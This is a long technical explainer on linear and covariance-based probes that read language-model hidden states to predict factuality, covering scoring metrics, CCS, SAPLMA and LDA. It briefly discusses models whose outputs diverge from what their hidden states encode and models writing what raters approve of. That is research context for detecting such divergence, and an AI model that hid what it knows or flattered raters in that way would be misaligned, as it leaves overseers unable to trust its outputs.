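# Linear and covariance-based probes for factuality and calibration across transformer layers

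## What a factuality probe reads and how it is scored

A factuality probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate whether the text is true. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so these internal numbers are often a better sign of falsehood than the wording. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Some also use covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. A researcher can fit either kind at any layer, and the choice of layer affects both how well the probe separates true from false text and how reliable its output is as a probability.

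### Hidden states and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers with the same basic design. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. An embedding turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and a last step converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

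A token's hidden state, which many papers call an activation, is the vector that the transformer holds for that token after a given layer. It has the same length at every layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) probes three small models whose hidden states have between 2,048 and 3,072 entries. A 20-token sentence passing through 36 layers produces 720 of these vectors, and a researcher has to decide which of them to read.

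Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

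Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Expanding the formula back to the first layer shows that the hidden state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. A signal that becomes readable at layer 12 may therefore well still be readable at layer 20. But later layers also add other information, and some may remove what earlier layers wrote, so the last layer is not necessarily the best one to probe.

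Most probes read the last token. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that nothing guarantees the signal will reach that token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the claim becomes true or false at "Latvia", so a probe on the full stop depends on the model having carried the signal one token further.

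Training a probe leaves the language model alone. The researcher runs the model over a set of labelled texts, stores the hidden states from the chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier to the stored vectors. For a linear probe the classifier is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per entry, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With 2,048 entries, that makes 2,049 numbers to learn, against billions in the model itself. *LUMOS* (2026) and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) both repeat the exercise at every layer, rescaling the features first, and then pick the layer whose probe ranks examples best. Models differ in height, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 21 of a 36-layer model sits at a relative depth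 of 0.58.

### Three targets under one name

The word "factuality" covers at least three different things that a probe may predict, and each has its own way of producing labels.

Some probes judge statements that the researcher supplies, and the labels come from how the researcher built the list. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used example, the True-False dataset that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from reliable sources and made false ones by swapping in a random value, so that "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" became a claim that the number is 34. This method takes little effort and gives clean labels, but random swaps produce absurdities, such as a zebra that flies, and a probe may learn to detect absurdity rather than falsehood.

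Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise another problem with curated lists, which is that the labels reflect real-world facts the model may not have learned in training. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model trained on text that never mentions Bissau has no basis for treating it as false. Their own lists therefore include a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", that are neither true nor false.

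Other probes judge the model's own answer to a question. Each answer must be graded to produce a label, usually by a program because there are tens of thousands of them. Bhandari and colleagues count an answer as correct if its text roughly matches the reference answer. When asked about obscure people and places in the PopQA question set, Llama-3.2-3B requested clarification in 21.7% of its attempts, for instance because several people share a name. String matching marks all of these requests as factual errors. They made up only about 1% of replies to the better-known TriviaQA questions, so a probe trained on TriviaQA has seen few of them before it is tested on PopQA.

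The common alternative is a judging model, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference and decides whether they mean the same thing. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares a judging model and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, with human graders on 200 answers. The judging model's agreement score with the human consensus was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the two methods disagree, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller, though hardly small enough to make word overlap a good measure. Judging models still need checking on each new task. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 700 of its judge's decisions by hand. In *HALP* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, the judge matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples.

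A forecast is a third kind of target. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, train probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question about a future event will prove right. The correct answer is taken from what later happens, and a judging model only has to recognise that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" name the same thing. The right-or-wrong label means something different here than it does for an ordinary answer, because there is no fact yet for the model to have stored when it answers, and a sensible forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck.

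A probe that works for one of these targets may fail on another because the useful cues differ. On a curated list, implausibility helps a probe identify false items. It helps much less among the model's own answers, since all of them were plausible enough for the model to generate. There, a probe can often score well by separating questions that are easy for the model from those that are far too hard. In forecasting, much depends on the evidence supplied. The forecasting model of Sarfati and colleagues was right at least 86% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 33% of the time or less when they did not.

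Servedio and colleagues compared probe accuracy on curated statements and on a model's own answers, using a small neural network that is slightly more flexible than a linear probe. At the middle layer of Llama 2-7B, the probe classified about 83% of Azaria and Mitchell's curated statements correctly. When they trained and tested the same kind of probe on the model's own TriviaQA answers, average accuracy stayed below 60% at every layer they tried. Part of that drop occurred because they kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This removed question difficulty as a cue, so the probe had the harder task of telling right answers from wrong answers to the same question.

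### Paired examples and the model's own answers

Test sets also differ in where the answers come from. With paired examples, the researcher supplies a true answer and a false one for each question. *LUMOS* mixes sources, taking the correct answer from the dataset and the incorrect one from the model's own output, or from the remaining answer choices if the model gave no incorrect answer. Either way, the probe is tested on correct answers that the model might never have produced. A good result then means that the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers when the model is shown both, but not necessarily that the probe would catch the model's mistakes in use.

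Pairing also fixes the share of correct answers at one half, but in use the share can be almost anything. Xi and colleagues found that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B was right on 72.9% of its attempts at TriviaQA and 6.6% of its attempts at SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. A probe trained on an even split reflects that split in its constant $b$, so its probabilities on SimpleQA-Verified would tend to be far too high even if it ranked the answers well.

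### Ranking: AUROC

Putting answers in a good order is called discrimination, and the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score. With $n_1$ correct answers and $n_0$ incorrect ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{n_1 \times n_0}$$

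and a tie counts as half a pair. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs. The 0.9 and the 0.7 each beat both wrong answers, and the 0.4 beats the 0.2 but loses to the 0.6. Five pairs out of six come out right, an AUROC of 5/6 or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1. Some papers, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* among them, train the probe to give errors the higher score, which swaps the roles and leaves the reading of the number unchanged.

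A probe's AUROC depends on which pairs of answers are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates comparisons across questions, where a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, from comparisons between two answers to the same question, where recognising hard questions does not help. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was 0.650 on one model and 0.637 on another. Depending on the dataset, this was 0.07 to 0.24 below the AUROC for all answers pooled. Most published AUROCs are pooled, so they largely measure how well a probe identifies the areas a model knows about.

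The labels matter just as much. *The Illusion of Progress* tests a simple detector, based on the probabilities Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, on the same set of the model's answers under both kinds of grading. The detector's AUROC was 0.852 with word-overlap labels but only 0.584, not far above chance, with labels from the judging model.

### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated probe gives 0.7, about 70% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

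$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average predicted probability. If a bin has ten predictions at 0.8 and six are correct, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.2. If another bin has ten predictions at 0.3 and three are correct, its gap is zero, so the ECE over all twenty is 0.1. The result depends partly on where the bin edges fall.

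The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the ten predictions at 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 for each of the six correct answers and 0.64 for each of the four wrong ones, so the Brier score is 0.28. If the probe had given 0.6 to all ten, the Brier score would have been 0.24 and the ECE zero, but a probe that gives every answer the same number has an AUROC of 0.5 and can't be used to find errors. A probe that gave 1 to the six correct answers and 0 to the rest would have a Brier score of zero. The Brier score is a fair overall measure because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it is poor for diagnosis because a bad score can come from either one.

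Conversely, a probe can rank answers well but give them bad probabilities. Dividing the five scores from the AUROC example by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 5/6. But the average probability is now 0.056, while 60% of the answers are correct, so the ECE with all five in one bin is 0.544.

Real models' confidence scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Verbalized confidence is the probability of being correct that a model states in its output. On the EntityQuestions dataset, Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 and an ECE of 0.529. The model tended to state lower confidence for its wrong answers, but that confidence was still much too high. In the forecasting study of Sarfati and colleagues, a probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's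 ECE was less than half as large (0.044 against 0.093).

Within a single model, a probe's discrimination and calibration can vary differently with depth. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports linear probes on mathematics problems whose AUROC is close to 1 at most layers, but whose ECE is high in the lower layers and falls markedly towards the middle. Someone who looked only at AUROC would miss how much the choice of layer affects calibration.

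The S-shaped function in the probe's formula always returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily a probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that several common probes measure distance from a dividing line between true and false, and that the function only rescales this distance.

### Three uses of "covariance"

The covariance of two features is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of features. Computing one requires many vectors, which papers on factuality take from three places.

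In the first case the vectors come from different examples. Bhandari and colleagues take one hidden state from each training example, all at the same layer, and compute how the features vary among examples with the same label. They had about 640,000 examples for one of their models and about 1.2 million for each of the other two. This is the within-class covariance, $\Sigma$. It corrects the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of correct examples minus that of incorrect ones:

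$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}})$$

The correction gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. This method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and it produces a covariance-adjusted probe. The matrix helps set the weights during training, but the probe is still linear and, like other linear probes, takes one hidden state at a time once trained.

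The covariance probes of Sarfati and colleagues work on the tokens of a single text. If $X$ is the table of hidden states with one row for each of the text's $N$ tokens, the probe computes

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that first reduce each hidden state to a few features. Every text gets its own small matrix $\phi(X)$, which records how strongly those features occur together across its tokens, and a linear readout turns the matrix into a score. Strictly speaking this is an uncentred covariance, because the formula does not subtract the averages first. A probe of this sort is a covariance-pooling probe. It can respond to a combination of features that a plain average over tokens would blur.

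EigenScore, which Servedio and colleagues trace to a 2024 method called INSIDE, uses sampled answers instead. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, takes a vector from the hidden states for each answer, and measures how widely the vectors spread. A wide spread suggests that the model is giving different answers and may be guessing. This method needs no labels or training, but it requires generating several answers per question and misses errors that the model repeats. Liang and colleagues illustrate this weakness of agreement measures with a mathematics question for which the sampled answers agree but are all wrong.

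*The Illusion of Progress* compares two measures that use the covariance of hidden states in different senses. EigenScore computes it across several answers to the same question, while LogDet computes it from a single answer. LogDet therefore measures variation across tokens, as a covariance-pooling probe does, but it needs no training.

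## Linear probes: finding a direction that separates true from false

### Training by logistic regression

Logistic regression is the usual way to choose a linear probe's weights, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) use it in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. One of their datasets has 4,135 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test that centres on common misconceptions. Each answer is labelled factual or hallucinated (fluent but false).

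They first run a model such as Llama-3.1-8B over every text and keep the last token's hidden state at one layer. This gives a table with 4,135 rows, one per answer, and 4,096 columns, one per entry of the hidden state.

Next they standardize each column of the table by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all columns vary on the same scale. They compute the mean and standard deviation from the training rows alone, because using the test rows would leak information about them into the probe.

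Then they fit the weights. Let $y_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$ be the probability that the probe gives it. In the convention of most software, logistic regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \bigl[-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives little probability to the correct label. A true text adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being true, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The term in front is the L2 penalty, half the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. A smaller constant $C$ makes this penalty stronger relative to the cross-entropy. The expression has a single minimum, so the software arrives at the same probe wherever it starts.

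For a new text, a score $w \cdot h + b$ of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Lee and colleagues measure performance with five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts with the same mix of labels, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once.

Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The probe measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction, and the states it assigns a probability of 0.5 form a flat boundary between "true" and "false". Much of the early research on these probes was about whether language models have a general "truth direction" that works for statements of any topic and form.

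### Contrast-consistent search: training without labels

Logistic regression needs labels, and people can only label what they can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without labels. They worried that a model might repeat human errors or learn to write whatever human raters approve of, so they wanted a signal of truth that does not depend on human judgement. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

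CCS takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and the researcher stores a hidden state from each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word itself. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. A linear probe then gives the two versions the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

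$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It is also zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term after it penalizes pairs in which neither probability is low. If a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 1 and 0, the loss is zero. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.75 in the first example.

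The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the probe's 0s and 1s leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice.

They tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review and answering questions about a passage. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer that the model gave higher probability was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction that made both answers equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, which is 12.5 points higher than CCS, which uses no labels.

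In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states therefore seem to hold information about the right answers that the model's output doesn't reflect. The unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The result also depended on which hidden states CCS used. When it used states from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

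A simpler method did nearly as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues subtracted the two hidden states in each pair and found the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component. This method reached 70.1% without a consistency term.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, as a perfect truth probe would. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may not be able to express them, or training may not find them.

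Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS finds. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then trained CCS on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy at predicting whether the reviews were positive fell to chance, and many of the 50 training runs instead produced probes that separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

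*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traced this behaviour to the confidence term. On statements about cities, CCS was 99% accurate with Llama-2-7B. It was still 98% accurate with only the confidence term, but 70% accurate with only the consistency term. The confidence term favours scores far from zero, which pushes the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. For simple statements about cities, truth is one of those directions. For harder material it may not be, and the result then depends on the probe's random starting point. On SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

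Schouten and Bloem replaced the two terms with a single requirement: along the right direction, the sum of the two hidden states in a pair should vary little compared with the hidden states themselves. Finding this direction is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the method needs no random start, which makes it more reliable. It is about as accurate as CCS, but it does not resolve the objection of Farquhar and colleagues, since a random word at the end of a prompt could also meet the new requirement.

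### SAPLMA and the True-False dataset

About four months after CCS appeared, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training with labels. Their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, although it is often grouped with linear probes. For an input hidden state with 4,096 entries, it has about 1.09 million parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097.

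Their True-False dataset has 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They always trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the facts of one subject. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2-7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With Llama 2-7B, it was 92% for cities but only 69% for elements. Showing OPT-6.7B a few labelled examples and then asking it directly gave an accuracy of 54%, barely above chance.

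Servedio and colleagues trained 20 probes per layer and closely reproduced SAPLMA's averages for both models. They also confirmed from the code that SAPLMA uses the last token's hidden state, since the original paper mentions only in passing that it uses the final word.

A network of this size can memorize some of its training data. To measure how much, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on randomly shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorizing. Its accuracy was 62.5% on the shuffled training data, compared with 86.4% on the real training data. Memorizing therefore accounts for some of the fit, but it would not help on a new topic.

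SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was 64% at best, because SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 48.6% were. Its AUROC at the same layer was 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the others to 71%. The classifier's ranking was better than its probabilities, which were far too high for this kind of text.

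### The geometry of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to linear probes to test whether one direction can separate true from false across very different kinds of statements. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and chose statements simple enough that the models very likely knew the facts. One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in, another contains translations of Spanish words, and two contain number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote versions of the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

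Each false statement about a city names a wrong country, drawn in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might be true more often than average, and a probe could learn that pattern instead of learning to separate true from false.

The negated statements help separate truth from plausibility. For the plain city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. For the negated ones the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made 10,000 fragments of ordinary text that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These fragments state no facts, so a probe trained on them can learn only plausibility.

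The mass-mean probe, tested alongside logistic regression and CCS, needs no optimization. Its direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, $\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.

A small example shows how the mean difference can differ from the direction logistic regression finds. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, starts at (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and is shifted by either (3, 3) or (−3, −3) depending on the topic. The true statements then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The mean difference is (2, 0). Scoring along it uses only the first entry, so the true statement at (−2, −3) ranks below the false one at (2, 3). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out the topic and gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones a score of −1.

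Logistic regression classifies better here, but its direction differs from the one along which the hidden state changes with truth. Schouten and Bloem likewise distinguish a direction that separates two classes from one along which shifting a hidden state would change its class. The two coincide only if other features do not interfere. Correcting the mean difference for within-class covariance turns it into a separating direction, as the next section explains.

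On the two larger models, all three kinds of probe transferred well. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly. Training on opposites together, such as "larger" with "smaller" or city statements with their negations, improved transfer. A feature like plausibility correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other, so a probe trained on both is less likely to rely on it. Probes trained on the plausibility control did poorly overall, and worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable, so the truth probes must have picked up more than plausibility. On the smallest model, the mean difference probe transferred less well than the other two.

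The mean difference did best at changing the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the hidden states of false translation statements and checking whether the model then labelled them true. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model was as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. On the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, though the two classify translation statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed to 0.58 against 0.55.

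In this test, the mean-difference direction computed from the plausibility control scored 0.70 on the 13-billion-parameter model, even though it predicts truth poorly on many datasets. A direction that changes a model's verdict therefore may not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also note that all their statements are uncontroversial, so they cannot tell whether a direction represents what is true or what is commonly believed.

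### Why the penalty matters

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane, however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one line. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one. A perfect training score on 1,000 labelled statements is therefore no evidence that the probe can separate true from false in statements it wasn't trained on.

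Once a probe separates all its training examples, doubling the weights pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the cross-entropy further. Without a penalty on their size, the weights would grow for as long as training continued, and the probe would end up giving nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1.

The L2 penalty stops this growth. It also pulls the probe towards the mean difference, which follows from the formula for logistic regression. At the lowest point of that expression,

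$$w = C\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,h_i$$

If $C$ is very small, the weights are so small that every $p_i$ is close to the overall share of true statements. The sum is then proportional to $\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A stronger penalty moves the probe from the boundary that best fits the training data towards a difference of averages, which is much less sensitive to chance patterns in a few examples.

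The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that the best setting lies between these extremes. They measured AUROC at the best layer and averaged it over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples. The mean difference alone scored 0.834, logistic regression without a penalty 0.928, and logistic regression with a strong penalty 0.952. CCS scored only 0.537, but Burns and colleagues designed it for yes-no questions, which are very different from the answers and dialogue replies in these datasets.

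Lee and colleagues compared two penalty strengths on instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Lowering $C$ from 1.0 to 0.001 raised the AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957, so the probe put about a third fewer pairs in the wrong order. A last-layer probe gained more, rising from 0.889 to 0.921. Many of the gains that papers report for more elaborate probes are no larger than these, so a comparison is fair only if the simple probe also has a well-chosen penalty. The value 0.001 will not suit every dataset, because the cross-entropy is a sum over examples and the same $C$ therefore gives a stronger penalty when there are fewer examples.

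With very few labels, it can help to restrict the probe further. Lee and colleagues tried partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which first reduces the hidden state to a few directions that vary closely with the label. The first direction is the mean difference. PLS-DA with three directions did better than logistic regression on the full hidden state when there were 200 labelled examples or fewer, but worse when there were 500 or more.

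A probe can also work nearly as well with a small fraction of the hidden state's entries. Lee and colleagues looked for the most useful entries, which they call neurons, by training a probe with an L1 penalty. This penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. They ranked the entries by weight and trained a new L2 probe on the top ones. With 200 entries, about 5% of the total, the AUROC was 0.933, which they report as 98.3% of the full probe's. Guessing already scores 0.5, so that percentage slightly overstates how much performance the 200 entries keep. Counting only the part above 0.5, they keep about 96%. With 100 entries the AUROC was 0.919, and with 50 it was 0.896.

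Many entries carry overlapping information. A random choice of 100 entries still reached 0.840, and when Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five different portions of the data, only four of the top 20 entries came up every time. A researcher can therefore discard most of the entries to make a probe smaller, but should not treat the ones that remain as a fixed set of "truth neurons".

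## Adjusting a linear probe for the covariance of the hidden states

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for variation unrelated to truth, such as topic, length and wording. The covariance is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, and researchers disagree about whether this explains why more complex probes sometimes do better.

### Deriving the LDA direction

Suppose the hidden states of correct answers follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean $\mu_1$. Those of incorrect answers follow another, with mean $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant that both classes share, the logarithm of the density of class $k$ at $h$ is

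$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

Multiplying this out produces the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is the same for both classes and drops out of the difference between them. What remains, in the derivation that Bhandari and colleagues give, is linear in $h$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid h)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid h)}=w\cdot h+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

$$b=\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}-w\cdot\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

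Here $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the difference between the means, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of correct and incorrect answers. The result has the same form as a logistic regression probe. If the assumptions hold, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

The same direction also comes out without bell curves. A good direction puts the class means far apart compared with the spread inside each class, so it should maximize

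$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

Substituting $u=\Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns the denominator into the squared length of $u$ and the numerator into $(u\cdot\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)^2$. The ratio is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, so $w$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, a direction known as the Fisher discriminant.

Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with a difference in class means of (1, 1) and variances within each class of 4 and 0.25. LDA divides each entry of the mean difference by that feature's variance, which gives the direction (0.25, 4). If the scores along a direction are normally distributed within each class, the AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, where $D$ is the gap between the classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below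 $x$.

| Score | Gap between means | Standard deviation | $D$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| $h_2$ alone | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference, $h_1+h_2$ | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| LDA, $0.25h_1+4h_2$ | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The mean difference does worse than the second feature alone, because it adds the noise of the first feature at full weight.

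LDA can also use one quantity to cancel the noise in another. We can describe the same example by the sum $s=h_1+h_2$ and the difference $t=h_1-h_2$. The average of $t$ is the same in both classes, so $t$ alone ranks answers at chance. But the noise of the first feature enters both $s$ and $t$, and their correlation is 0.88. The LDA score is proportional to $s-0.88t$. Subtracting $0.88t$ leaves the gap of 2 between the class means unchanged and cuts the variance from 4.25 to 0.94, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93.

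### The covariance form of the mass-mean probe

The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark has a second form that includes this correction:

$$p=\sigma(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h)$$

They compute the covariance $\Sigma$ after subtracting the class mean from each statement's hidden state, and they note that the resulting probe coincides with LDA. The probe has no constant $b$ because they centre the data first.

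They also describe the correction as a change of coordinates, called whitening. Multiplying every hidden state by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the space so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. In those coordinates, the mean difference is already the best direction. In the example, whitening halves the first feature and doubles the second, so the mean difference becomes (0.5, 2). Its length is 2.06, equal to $D$ for the LDA score.

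Marks and Tegmark prove that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as LDA. When the two methods disagree in practice, it is because the data are limited, the weights are penalized, or the hidden states are not Gaussian.

They use the covariance form only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. For transfer to other datasets they use the plain mean difference, since the covariance among statements about cities, for example, may not describe the variation among Spanish translations. The transfer results for their mean difference probe were therefore obtained without the covariance correction.

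### Why the matrix may have no inverse

For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and the researcher has to estimate all of them from examples. Each example supplies one deviation from its class mean, and with $n$ examples and two classes, at most $n-2$ of these deviations are linearly independent. If there are fewer than 4,098 examples, the estimated variance is exactly zero along some directions. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero along those directions.

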